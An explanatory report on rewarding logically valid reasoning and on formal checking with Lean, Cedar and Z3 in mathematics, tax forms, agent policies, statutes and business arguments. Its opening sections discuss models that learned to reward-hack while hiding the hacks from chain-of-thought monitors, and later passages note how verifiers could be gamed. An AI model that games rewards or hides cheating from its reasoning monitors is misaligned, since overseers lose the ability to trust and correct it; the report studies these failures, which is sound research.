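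| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of terms related to hacking | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% is a drop in words, not in the number of hacks the model admitted. If the 26% rise fairly reflects the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. The model still mentioned most of its hacks at the end of the run. But anyone who judged the run by its vocabulary would have thought hacking had become much rarer, when it had become more common.

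In a comparable run after Google hid the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the thoughts caused the decline.

### Would a reward for valid steps have the same effect?

Google's penalty for a hack was smaller when the reasoning did not mention it, which gave the model an incentive to leave hacks out of its reasoning. A reward for validity does not create the same incentive, because leaving out an admission does not make the next deduction valid or the argument sound.

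The risk depends on which text the reward covers. Suppose it requires every sentence of the private reasoning to be a valid deduction. Useful working includes guesses, dead ends and remarks such as "the answer is probably false, so I'll look for a way to prove that", none of which is a valid deduction. A model could raise its reward by dropping them, although they often best explain how it reached its answer. The text would become tidier and less informative, much as in Google's run, even if no one penalised admissions.

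Rewarding validity also doesn't discourage the shortcut of guessing an answer and then finding a valid argument for it, because the model still receives the full reward. This shortcut does less harm than a hack, which fails to do the task, because a valid argument supports its conclusion no matter how the model found it.

Reasoning can also become unfaithful without a penalty on admissions. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models learned to hack while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. This happened when training included a KL penalty, a common term that discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour. PRoSFI's training also includes a KL penalty, though with a small weight of 0.001, so its step reward is not the only pressure on what the model writes.

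On the other hand, exposing private reasoning to a reward does not always do visible damage. OpenAI discovered that the language models grading some of its training runs had accidentally been able to see the private reasoning of the models in training. It concluded that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis. Perhaps the pressure was too weak or indirect to matter, since OpenAI's earlier warning was about strong, direct supervision.

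Google's result is therefore a good reason not to penalise a model for what its private reasoning reveals, but weaker evidence about rewarding logical validity. A direct test would train models with and without step rewards on problems that offer a shortcut, such as a leaked answer, and count how often their reasoning mentions using it. PRoSFI's experiments did not include this comparison.

### Arguments to check and thoughts to monitor

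People disagree about rewarding reasoning partly because they want the reasoning for different purposes. Those who want to check a conclusion need a valid argument, which lets them do so without trusting the model. Faithfulness adds little for this purpose, and mathematicians do not usually ask whether a proof reflects how its author found it. Step rewards also appear to reduce the number of right answers reached for bad reasons, since PRoSFI improved judged soundness.

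People who want to know whether a model is cheating need reasoning that the model had no incentive to polish. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. If training rewarded the model for how its reasoning looks, reasoning that shows no cheating is ambiguous, because the model may have behaved well or may have learned what to leave out.

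If private reasoning is left unrewarded, nothing directly corrects its invalid steps. It is also hard to keep rewards away from private reasoning consistently, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all accidentally let rewards affect it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for this, but notes that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on monitoring such reasoning.

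### Checking only the final argument

One compromise is to let the model think freely, have it write a separate argument, and check only that argument. PRoSFI does this by having the model put its free reasoning in one marked part of the response and its structured steps in another. Only the structured steps go to the prover, so an admission in the free reasoning cannot affect the score. This separation is easier to enforce with a prover than with a language-model grader, whose score can depend on anything in the transcript it receives.

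Several other methods leave some of the model's prose unchecked, though not all of them were designed to protect it:

| Method | What the reward depends on | Prose it does not check |
|---|---|---|
| PRoSFI | Structured steps and answer | Free reasoning before the steps |
| LeanPRM's checker | Step labels and verdict on the proof | Reasoning before the labels |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Lean proof and, early in training, whether it contains the planned lemmas | The rest of the written reasoning |
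| VeriLogic | Verdicts, Lean proofs, consistency and final answer | Short explanation in each path |

The checker that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained gets no reward if it leaves out its reasoning section, but the reward does not depend on what that section contains.

The unchecked private reasoning still changes during training, because PRoSFI's advantage applies to the whole response. Suppose two responses to the same problem are fully verified, but one's private reasoning contains a careful derivation and the other's begins "I'll guess false and work backwards". Training reinforces both equally, so it doesn't push the model to hide the guess or to stop guessing. The same network writes both parts, so the tidy style rewarded in the final argument could spread to the private reasoning. A developer who adopts the compromise would need to test for that.

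This compromise seems better than rewarding every sentence of the private reasoning when the goal is to train models to write arguments that people can check. It keeps the benefit of formal checking and removes the most direct incentive to hide things. The final argument should then count as a justification of the answer, not as a record of how the model found it.

A model's private reasoning may leave out much of its computation even when training applies no reward to that reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequential thinking. Researchers would need to examine such a model's internal states as well as its text to learn how it reached an answer.

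Turning those states into words also has problems. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines a test that a description passes if another system can reconstruct the internal state from it. Models could pass by giving only the gist or by using a private code, and training them to pass made them do this more. The paper's successful method was to train the model under study to keep chosen information where a simple probe could find it. In a small controlled setting, an auditor could then recover 100% of that information, up from 37%. The method works only for information that researchers choose in advance.

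## Which subjects can be checked step by step?

Checking a model's final argument separately works only if someone can translate it into a formal language without changing its meaning. How well this works depends on four conditions.

Lean can check a subject step by step only if its terms have fixed definitions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which leaves open whether "vehicle" includes bicycles. Lean can check reasoning that uses either definition, but a person has to decide which one to use.

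People also have to agree on the premises, because Lean does not test them.

Lean is suited only to checking reasoning in which each conclusion is meant to follow strictly from the premises. A doctor who infers flu from a fever and a cough is drawing a probable conclusion, so Lean would reject that step even if the medical judgment were sound.

Finally, there has to be some way to tell whether the translation is right. This condition varies most from subject to subject:

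| Subject | What fixes the terms | Where the premises come from | What can test the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Definitions in the library or paper | Proved theorems and stated hypotheses | A person who reads the Lean statement |
| Logic puzzles | The puzzle's rules | The clues | Counting the solutions |
| Software | The programming language | The specification | Users who know what the program should do |
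| Tax forms | Cells and official instructions | The taxpayer's entries | Completed returns |
| Company rules for AI agents | The fields of each request | The agent's request and its context | Recorded requests that someone has judged |
| Statutes | Legal definitions, often incomplete | The facts of a case | Lawyers |

### Mathematics, branch by branch

Mathematics meets the first three conditions better than any other subject, so the main practical limit is often the coverage of Lean's library. If a step involves an object that nobody has defined in Lean, the translator must first write the definition, which adds another chance of error.

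Mathlib has more than 100,000 definitions and 200,000 theorems, according to the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*. *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026) says that Mathlib covers large parts of algebra, topology, analysis, geometry, number theory, category theory and combinatorics. But it covers much less geometry than algebra, and geometry also had the lowest proof rate in FormalStep.

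Published lists of missing topics can overstate what Mathlib lacks. The community keeps one list of the undergraduate topics in Mathlib, drawn from the French curriculum, and another of those not yet covered. In *Question about Undergraduate mathematics in mathlib* (Kirkpatrick, 2025), a user points out that the list of missing topics included the special linear group, although Mathlib already had it. Kim Morrison replied that the list is often out of date.

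AI systems are now quickly formalising mathematics that Mathlib lacks. The classification of finite simple groups originally took about 100 mathematicians and 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents under human direction formalised it in 24 days, in about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Nine days after releasing that work, Axiom published a formal version of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. According to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, this version has about 16 million lines, and every Lean declaration links to the passage it formalises. The links don't guarantee that the translation is faithful, but they make it much easier to check.

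A large library is not necessarily useful for checking new steps. Avigad and colleagues expect Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value as code. They also describe a sphere-packing project whose members tried to clean up AI-written Lean, then found it quicker to throw the code away and start again. Axiom presents its Stacks library as reusable, but that won't be clear until other people try to use it in their own projects.

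Formalisation catches mistakes that readers miss. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports an issue in a published argument for one of the theorems that the classification needs, and proves that theorem a different way. Three of OpenAI's 722 papers have been retracted because of a sign error, and the Xena Project notes that none of the three came with Lean code.

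Mathematicians also use Lean to check long arguments in stages. Taylor says a typical paper on partial differential equations has more than 100 pages and divides into five or six nearly independent parts. A mistake in any part can invalidate the whole paper, so Taylor formalises finished parts as checkpoints before taking risks with the rest. About ten hours of classes prepared Taylor to check that AI-written Lean stated the results correctly.

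Lean can check some of the reasoning in subjects that use mathematics. Lean's news page lists libraries for economic theory and mathematical statistics among the launches of June 2026. In economics, Lean can show that a result follows from a model's assumptions about buyers and sellers, but testing whether real buyers and sellers behave that way requires data.

### Logic puzzles

Puzzles suit formal checking because their authors design them to meet the conditions. Suppose Ann and Bob each always tell the truth or always lie, and Ann says, "We are both liars." Let A mean that Ann tells the truth and B that Bob does. Ann's statement is true exactly when she is truthful, so the whole puzzle is one premise:

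$$A \leftrightarrow (\neg A \land \neg B)$$

If Ann were truthful, her statement would make her a liar, so she is a liar. Her statement is therefore false, which means they aren't both liars, so Bob tells the truth. Lean can check each of these steps against the premise.

Puzzles also allow a quick test of the translation. A good puzzle has exactly one solution, so a program can try all four combinations of truth-teller and liar and count how many work. If the translator leaves out Bob, the premise becomes "A if and only if not A", which has no solution, so the test catches the mistake. But if the translator writes "or" instead of "and", there is still exactly one solution, in which Ann is truthful and Bob lies, and the test doesn't reveal that this answer is wrong.

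Puzzles and machine-generated logic problems are therefore convenient for training, but they don't require deciding what the premises are, which is the hardest part of most real arguments.

### Software with a written specification

A program is already in a formal language, but the description of what it should do still needs to be translated into one. Lean can express both. In an October 2026 interview, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura explains that users can write code in Lean, state properties the code should have, and prove them.

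For a program that sorts lists of numbers, the claim could be:

```
theorem sort_correct (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (mySort xs).Perm xs
```

The first half means that no number in the output is larger than a later one, and the second means that the output contains the same numbers as the input. A proof of this theorem covers every possible list, not just the ones someone has tested.

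Both halves are necessary. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the first, because an empty list has nothing out of order. Lean would accept a proof of that half alone, and a model rewarded for proving it could earn full marks with a useless program. People who know what sorting means will spot the omission, but a missing requirement in a payment system or a hospital database may be much harder to notice.

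The premises need the same care. Lean's news page also mentions Bob DyLean, a framework for symbolic analysis of cryptographic protocols. Such analyses usually assume the encryption is unbreakable and look for flaws in how the messages fit together. A proof based on that assumption rules out those flaws, but it doesn't cover attacks that break the encryption.

### Tax forms

Tax forms are unusually good candidates for step-by-step checking because officials have already turned the law into numbered cells, with instructions for computing each cell from others. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models translate 26 American federal and state forms into more than 10,000 lines of Lean.

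Their system, also called Law and Order, begins by extracting every cell from a form and creating an empty Lean function for it. A language model then fills in the functions from the official instructions. One cell for 2025 limits the deduction for state and local taxes. With shorter names, and leaving out the separate figures for married people who file separately, its function is roughly:

```
def saltDeduction (i : Inputs) : Float :=
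  let reduced := 40000 - 0.30 * notLessThanZero (i.agi - 500000)
  let cap := if reduced < 10000 then 10000 else reduced
  smallerOf (stateLocalTaxes i) cap
```

The deduction limit starts at $40,000 and falls by 30 cents for every dollar of income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. Someone with an income of $550,000 can therefore deduct at most $25,000. At $620,000 the formula would give $4,000, so the limit is $10,000.

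Next, the system runs the functions on completed returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, and compares every cell with the known value. If a value doesn't match, a model rewrites that cell's function and the system runs the returns again, for up to 20 rounds. The system has to check each cell because an error in the final tax bill wouldn't show which cell caused it. A wrong value spreads to every cell that depends on it, and some cells come at the end of chains of 30 calculations.

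Han and colleagues then froze the programs and tested them on returns that accountants had written separately. They compared their system with direct translation, which makes a single attempt, and with self-debugging, in which the model sees the results of a run and revises the program without being pointed to particular cells. They also had some models fill in the returns themselves, without writing a program. The table gives the percentage of 2025 returns with every cell correct:

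| Model | No program | No program, with web search | Direct translation | Self-debugging | *Law and Order* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38.0 | 66.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.0 | 64.0 | 52.5 | 95.0 | 85.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 55.0 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.0 | – | 62.5 | 95.0 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | 27.5 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 17.5 | 37.5 | 95.0 |
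| Qwen 3.6 8B | – | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The main comparison is between 66%, the best result without a program, and 100%, the best result with one. The paper reports 51 test returns, but 66% and most of the other percentages in the table are impossible with 51. The results without a program are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 returns, and the results with one are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40. If so, GPT-6 got 33 of 50 right by itself and 40 of 40 with a program. If the 40 returns are among the 50, GPT-6 alone got at least seven of them wrong, so writing a program still helped considerably. But a system with a true error rate of 7% would get all 40 right about one time in twenty.

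Writing a program at all made more difference than locating the faulty cell. Self-debugging matched or beat *Law and Order* for every model except GPT-5.5. The pattern reversed in the 2024 results, which do fit a total of 51 returns. GPT-5.5 scored 72.5% with self-debugging and 35.3% with *Law and Order*, while GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 did better with *Law and Order*. For those two models, however, *Law and Order* scored no higher than direct translation.

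GPT-5.5's poor result for 2024 shows how much one cell can matter. With *Law and Order* it got 91.4% of cells right, but it mistranslated the line that computes the refund, so every return with a refund due was wrong.

These scores come from running the functions on examples, not from proofs. Lean is used here as a programming language, and Han and colleagues note that C++ or Python would also work. A function can match every example and still be wrong in other cases. For instance, a version of the deduction above without the $10,000 minimum would pass every test return with an income below $600,000. For 2024, the returns used for repair covered 94.6% of the cells but only 44.0% of the branches, the alternative paths that an "if" creates. The 51 test returns covered 73.1% of the branches.

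Han and colleagues did use Lean for proofs in a smaller experiment. They sampled 50 cells and had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, compare Claude Opus 5.5's functions with reference versions. Claude Code proved 43 pairs equal for every possible input and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Six of the seven mistakes were Opus's. In one Virginia form, for example, Opus left a colon out of the label for a spouse's date of birth, so the program never counted a spouse as 65 or older. The seventh mistake was in the reference code, which used $400,000 for some widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 in the instructions. The 43 proofs therefore show that the two functions in each pair agree, but both could still depart from the instructions in the same way.

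The known cell values would be a natural source of step rewards for training a model to fill in tax returns, since each calculation can be checked against them without a human judge. Han and colleagues did not train a model this way.

### Company rules for AI agents

An AI agent acts by sending requests to other software, for example to open a patient's record or order a drug. Each request has named fields, so a rule about requests can use terms with fixed meanings. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translate written company rules into Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services for specifying who may do what. A separate program checks each request against the Cedar rules and blocks any that break them. The agent cannot persuade this program to allow a request, as it might persuade another language model. Mondl and colleagues chose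 Cedar partly because they consider languages such as Lean too cumbersome for this.

In this system, Gemini 3 Pro writes the rules. Cedar's formal tools reject rules that have syntax errors, contradict each other or can never apply. They don't check whether the rules match the original text, so another language model judges that.

Mondl and colleagues tested the system on an agent that works with medical records. Earlier researchers had written the agent's 88-rule policy with the help of GPT-5.2 and had coded 23 of the rules by hand. By their count, no run of the agent broke any of those 23 rules once the code was in place. The Cedar rules still blocked 167 of 300 runs with this code in place on ordinary tasks. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that the automatic translation covers more of the policy than the hand-written code does. However, some of the Cedar rules came from the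 earlier researchers' software, not from the policy text.

The blocked runs may also include many that were harmless. Of the 300 ordinary runs, 86 tried to change a record, and Cedar blocked 85. A single rule against all changes would have blocked all 86. The two policy rules that fired most often did so 416 times each across the experiments. They require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before any change. These blocks may be correct under the policy, but Mondl and colleagues measured coverage and did not count requests that Cedar blocked wrongly. They warn that developers tend to switch off protections that get in the way too often.

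Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it is hard to use for enforcing rules about the order of actions over a long session. It also can't block what the agent says to a user.

Amazon sells a service for that second problem, called Automated Reasoning checks, as part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. It turns a customer's policy document into variables and logical rules, which the customer can review and edit. When a chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the exchange into the same variables, and an automatic solver tests the answer against the rules. Suppose a policy grants parental leave to full-time staff after one year, and a chatbot promises it to someone who has worked full time for six months. The solver can show that the answer conflicts with the rule. But the check depends on accurate translations of both the policy and the conversation, and a mistake in either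 can let a bad answer pass.

### Statutes

Statutes have no completed returns to compare with, so *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a test that needs no reference answer. A language model translates a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. If Z3 finds the two logical versions equivalent, the rule passes. If they differ, a model decides which of the three translations first lost the meaning, and the system redoes that one and those after it, for up to three rounds.

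The researchers tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas. Before any repair, 45% to 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the subject. The best results came when GPT-5.2 translated and Claude Opus 4.6 located the errors; 136 of the 150 traffic rules and 72 of 76 hunting and fishing rules then passed. GPT-5.2 was poor at locating its own errors because it nearly always picked the first translation as the faulty one. Most of that bias came from instructions to examine the translations in order. When instructed to consider all three together, it picked the first in 9% of the re-examined traffic cases, down from 84%.

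A rule can pass this test and still be wrong. Suppose a law bans stopping on a bridge except in an emergency, and the first translation drops the exception. The English version made from it will lack the exception too, and so will the second logical version. Z3 compares only the two logical versions, which match. Repair adds to the risk because it stops once the versions agree, even if both are wrong. A model trained with this test as its reward could score well by writing rules simple enough to come through translation into English and back unchanged.

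One of the researchers judged whether 25 of the logical versions were faithful, without knowing the test's results. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful, but so were eight of the 11 that had failed. Passing is therefore a useful sign of a good translation, but a failure often reflects a problem in a later translation. The system also handles each rule separately, although statutes often refer to definitions and exceptions elsewhere.

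Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, went further and tested legal conclusions under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. For a given article of the law, a model wrote a short story about a possible case, a formal rule with conditions and exceptions, and a list of facts. A program applied the rule to the facts, and four other models scored the result for realism, form, logic and law. About 400 cases reached the required average score. Six reviewers selected 120 that seemed clear and sorted them into good and bad, and a legal expert reviewed their decisions.

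The method worked when an article granted a right under a short list of conditions. In one successful example, a customer of a fitness app wants to move her data to a competitor. The law gives her that right if she requests it, the data are about her, the company processes them automatically, and the processing rests on her consent or a contract. The formal rule has those four conditions and one exception, for harm to other people's rights. Under the rule, the company's refusal correctly has no effect on whether the right exists.

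The program failed on a case about health checks at a factory. The law allows an outside medical provider to process workers' health data, and the factory's personnel department wanted the underlying scores too. The formal rule treated the whole programme as one activity, which extended the provider's exception to the factory, so the program classified the factory's use as lawful. The error was in the rule, which the program had applied correctly. A better rule would test each organisation and purpose separately, but whoever writes it has to know that the law makes this distinction.

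Reviewers found similar trouble with rights that allow no exceptions, duties that people break by doing nothing, and obligations that depend on the level of risk. Nguyen and colleagues do not say how many of the 120 cases were bad, and no two reviewers judged the same case, so the study gives no error rate. But all the cases had already satisfied four AI reviewers on average, and people had picked them for clarity.

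In another bad case, a customer of an online pharmacy leaves the box for marketing emails unticked. Yet a language model listed as formal facts that the emails are necessary for the pharmacy's legitimate interests and that the customer's rights do not override those interests. Weighing those rights against those interests is the main legal question in such a case. Because the model had already answered it in the facts, there was almost nothing left to decide by applying the formal rule.

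## Why do business and everyday arguments resist formal checking?

The marketing-email case went wrong because a model had written the disputed judgement down as a fact. Ordinary business arguments invite the same mistake in almost every line. Suppose a bank manager writes: "The branch costs $400,000 a year and brings in $350,000. Closing it will save $50,000. Most customers will move to another branch. So we should close it." The argument is easy to follow, but its steps are of very different kinds:

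| Step | Kind | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 − 350,000 = 50,000 | Arithmetic | The two figures |
| Closing the branch will save $50,000 | Inference with unstated premises | All the costs stop, and all the income is lost |
| Most customers will move to another branch | Forecast | Evidence about how customers behave |
| The bank should close the branch | Judgement about aims | A view of when a saving justifies a closure |

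The second step is doubtful even before anyone considers what the bank is for. What a closure saves is

$$\text{saving} = \text{costs that stop} - \text{income lost}.$$

The closure saves the bank $50,000 a year if it stops paying all $400,000 in costs and loses all $350,000 in income. But the manager also expects most customers to stay with the bank. If the bank keeps 60% of the income, it loses only $140,000, and the net saving is $260,000. If every customer leaves and the bank still has to pay $100,000 a year in rent, only $300,000 of the costs stop, and the closure loses the bank $50,000 a year.

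### Making the whole argument pass

None of this prevents a Lean proof. Anyone can write the missing premises into the theorem as assumptions:

```
theorem close_branch (cost income saving : ℝ)
    (MostMove ShouldClose : Prop)
    (h₁ : cost = 400000)
    (h₂ : income = 350000)
    (h₃ : saving = cost - income)
    (h₄ : MostMove)
    (h₅ : saving > 0 → MostMove → ShouldClose) :
    ShouldClose := by
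  apply h₅
  · linarith
  · exact h₄
```

The last assumption, `h₅`, is that if the saving is positive and most customers move, the bank should close the branch. Applying it leaves two goals. `linarith` proves that the saving is positive, `h₄` supplies the claim about customers, and Lean accepts every step.

The proof establishes nothing about the branch. `h₁` and `h₂` copy the manager's figures, `h₃` contains the doubtful calculation, `h₄` assumes the forecast and `h₅` assumes the decision. Lean treats `MostMove` and `ShouldClose` as arbitrary statements, so the proof would work whatever they meant. If "should not close" replaced "should close" in both `h₅` and the conclusion, the same three tactics would prove the opposite recommendation.

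Any argument can be made valid by adding a premise. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, draw on earlier work in informal logic to point out that a non-deductive argument becomes valid with the added premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." This also works for many fallacies. For example, "His dog bit me, so all dogs are vicious" becomes valid with the added premise "If his dog bit me, then all dogs are vicious."

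A reward for valid steps is therefore useless if the model can add any premises. PRoSFI avoided this problem because its logic puzzles came with their premises. A business argument doesn't come with its premises, so someone has to decide which added premises are acceptable.

### Unstated premises

People leave premises out because their listeners can usually fill them in. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) gives the example of someone who hears a forecast of rain and concludes that you should take an umbrella, without stating the rule that connects the two.

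*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) gives a formal definition of such arguments. If P is the set of stated premises and c is the conclusion, the argument is incomplete when

$$P \nvdash c,$$

meaning that c does not follow from P. The additions that repair it are of two types, missing facts and missing rules of inference. In the branch argument, "the lease ends when the branch closes" would be a missing fact, and `h₅` is a missing rule.

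Arguments usually leave some of their premises unstated. Ryu and colleagues used a language model to rewrite 3,175 arguments, more than half of them written by language models, as lists of premises and a conclusion. The arguments had about eight premises each, and another model classified 41% of these, on average, as unstated. The figure was 52% for a set of short arguments from a debating handbook.

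Formal methods can look for missing premises by searching a store of known statements for ones that would complete the argument, but people have to build the store and choose among the candidates. A language model can suggest premises without such a store, and Feng and Hunter tested one on 420 pairs of statements from short argumentative texts. For related pairs, they told the model whether the first statement supported or contradicted the second and asked it for the connecting premises. Unrelated pairs got no added premises. For "Landfills also produce a lot of odor" and "Landfills are bad for handling our trash", the model supplied "Odor is a negative environmental impact." A program then translated the statements and any added premises into logic, and a solver tried to recover the relationship between the two statements.

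The solver was right for 43% of the pairs without added premises, 51% with one and 55.5% with four, compared with 33% for guessing. That is a weak result, given that the model had been shown the answer to two-thirds of the questions. The set-up is also risky, because a model told which verdict to support can look for premises that produce it. In the bank branch example, it could add `h₅` to support closure, or "a bank should never close the last branch in a town" to oppose it.

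### Vague words

Before someone can write "most customers" in Lean, they have to decide whether to count customers or weight them by their deposits. Suppose a bank branch has 1,000 customers, and 600 of them, who hold only a fifth of the deposits, move to another branch. The claim that most customers have left is true by headcount but false by deposits, because four-fifths of the money is still at the branch.

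The rule against vehicles in the park raises the same problem. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, distinguishes a word's core of settled meaning from a "penumbra" of debatable cases. A car is plainly a vehicle, but roller skates and toy cars are debatable. Deduction cannot settle the debatable cases because, in Hart's words, "Logic is silent on how to classify particulars". A good argument that an aeroplane is not a vehicle under the rule can be rational without being logically conclusive.

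Fuzzy logic, one formal approach to vagueness, replaces true and false with degrees of truth. "Most customers moved" might be true to degree 0.2 if 55% moved and fully true if 80% did. But people have to choose those numbers and decide what degree is enough to act on. Picking a sharp definition, such as more than half of the branch's income, is often simpler, and Lean can then check what follows from it. Hart thinks such choices should depend on the purpose of the rule. Here the manager mentions customers mainly to show that the bank won't lose much income, which is a reason to count income instead of people.

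### Conclusions that new facts overturn

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958). As Schauer (2008) recounts, Fuller challenged the supposedly clear cases by asking about a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, so the wording of the ban seems to settle the case, yet many people would hesitate to apply the ban once they learned that the truck was a memorial.

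Business conclusions are just as provisional. Suppose the manager learns that the other branch will itself close in six months. A sensible manager would reconsider, but adding this fact to the Lean theorem as `h₆` changes nothing, because Lean's logic never withdraws a conclusion when premises are added:

$$\text{if } \Gamma \vdash c, \text{ then } \Gamma, d \vdash c.$$

If c follows from a set of premises Γ, it still follows when any new premise d is added to Γ. The author could rewrite `h₅` to apply only if the other branch is staying open. The proof would then need a premise that the branch is staying open, and another premise ruling out each further exception, such as a new housing estate or a legal duty to keep a counter in the town.

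Several formal systems handle this better. Default logic, for example, allows rules such as "normally, close a branch that loses money", whose conclusions hold only until someone adds a fact that blocks them. People still have to write the exceptions and decide which rule wins when two conflict. Some of these systems assume that an exception doesn't apply if nobody has listed it. This closed-world assumption also caused the mismatch that Bao and colleagues found between Lean and a benchmark's labels. It is risky when the list comes from a busy manager, who may omit some exceptions. A user could define default logic inside Lean and check conclusions by its rules, but Lean would not supply the exceptions.

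### Forecasts and causes

Lean can express a forecast as a probability. Suppose the rent continues, so that closing stops $300,000 of costs. The manager thinks there is a 70% chance that the bank keeps 60% of the income, which would save $160,000 a year, and a 30% chance that it keeps only 10%, which would lose $15,000. The expected saving is

$$0.7 \times 160{,}000 - 0.3 \times 15{,}000 = 107{,}500.$$

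Lean can check this calculation and much harder ones, since Mathlib includes probability theory. The 70% has to come from data or from someone's judgement.

A valid argument guarantees little when its premises are uncertain. If an argument has five premises and each is 90% likely, the probability that all five are true can be as low as 50%. If the premises are independent, it is about 59%.

The forecast also depends on a claim about cause. The bank may have closed five branches before and found that 70% of their customers moved to another branch. If those five were all within walking distance of another branch and this one is ten miles from the nearest, the earlier closures are a poor guide to what will happen here. There are formal rules for such questions too. Given a diagram of which factors influence which, the rules determine whether the available data are enough to calculate the effect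 of an action. But people have to draw the diagram, and a missing arrow can make the answer wrong even if every step of the calculation is valid.

### Aims

The argument uses the word "should" only at the end. In the Lean version, `h₅` is the only premise that contains `ShouldClose`, so Lean could not prove the conclusion without it, however good the evidence about costs and customers. Someone has to add what the bank wants before facts about the branch can lead to a decision.

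Decision theory can represent aims by giving each outcome a value. Suppose closing the branch would save $50,000 a year, but 80 older customers would lose the only counter they can reach. If the directors value access at more than $625 a year for each of those customers, the branch should stay open, because 80 × 625 is 50,000. Lean can verify that threshold, but the directors have to say whether their valuation is above or below it. Deontic logics, which formalize obligation and permission, can represent a duty to shareholders alongside a duty to the town, but people have to state and rank those duties.

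Hart argues that judges should decide unclear cases by reference to aims, but the aims need not be good ones. A court serving a tyranny can reason just as intelligently towards its purposes. The same applies to automatic solvers, which *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) describes as value-neutral. The paper warns that one could formally prove a conspiracy theory whose logic is consistent but whose premises are false.

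### Sending only some claims to a solver

VERGE tries to avoid these obstacles by formalising only part of an answer. A language model breaks the answer into individual claims and sorts them. Mathematical, logical and temporal claims go to the solver Z3, while vague, probabilistic and common-sense claims go to a panel of language models. In the branch argument, the subtraction would go to Z3. The forecast would probably go to the panel, and so would the recommendation, which has no category of its own.

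The researchers also ran a version that sent every claim to Z3. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, fell from 30.5% to 15.2%, barely above the 14.2% the model scored when reasoning only in prose. Accuracy fell less with two other models, from 19.9% to 13.7% and from 17.2% to 14.7%. Singh and colleagues think a solver may reject a reasonable claim because nobody has written down the common-sense fact the claim depends on. On ZebraLogic's grid puzzles, where the clues contain all the information needed, sending every claim to Z3 made almost no difference (91.0% against 90.9%), while removing Z3 altogether reduced the score to 70.2%.

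Because of this sorting, a "verified" answer may contain very little proof. VERGE gives a claim a score of 1.0 if Z3 proves it and 0.9 if the language models merely support it. The manager's argument could score well with one proved subtraction and some agreement among models. Singh and colleagues warn that users may trust such results too much.

### What strict logic does to contracts

Contracts should suit formal checking, since lawyers try to leave as little as possible unsaid. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues tested this in *Know Your Limits* (2026) using ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs contract text with a claim, labelled by whether the text entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The original labels reflect how a reader would normally interpret the contract. Wang and colleagues relabelled a sample by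 strict logic, under which a claim is entailed only if the text and the claim's negation cannot both be true.

The largest change was that 71 "entailed" labels became "neutral". Another 18 moved from "contradicted" to "neutral", and only 18 moved from "neutral" to one of the other two. In one example, a contract allows the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". This doesn't strictly entail that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement, although it seems to. The agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure.

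It is unclear what share of the examples the 71 changes represent: about 18% if there were 400 examples, or 14% if there were 500. Wang and colleagues write that they relabelled 400, but the totals in their table add up to 500, and the final dataset has 610 after they added variants. The table lists 295 neutral examples, and the paper reports that always answering "neutral" would be right 48% of the time, which fits 295 out of 610 but not 295 out of 500.

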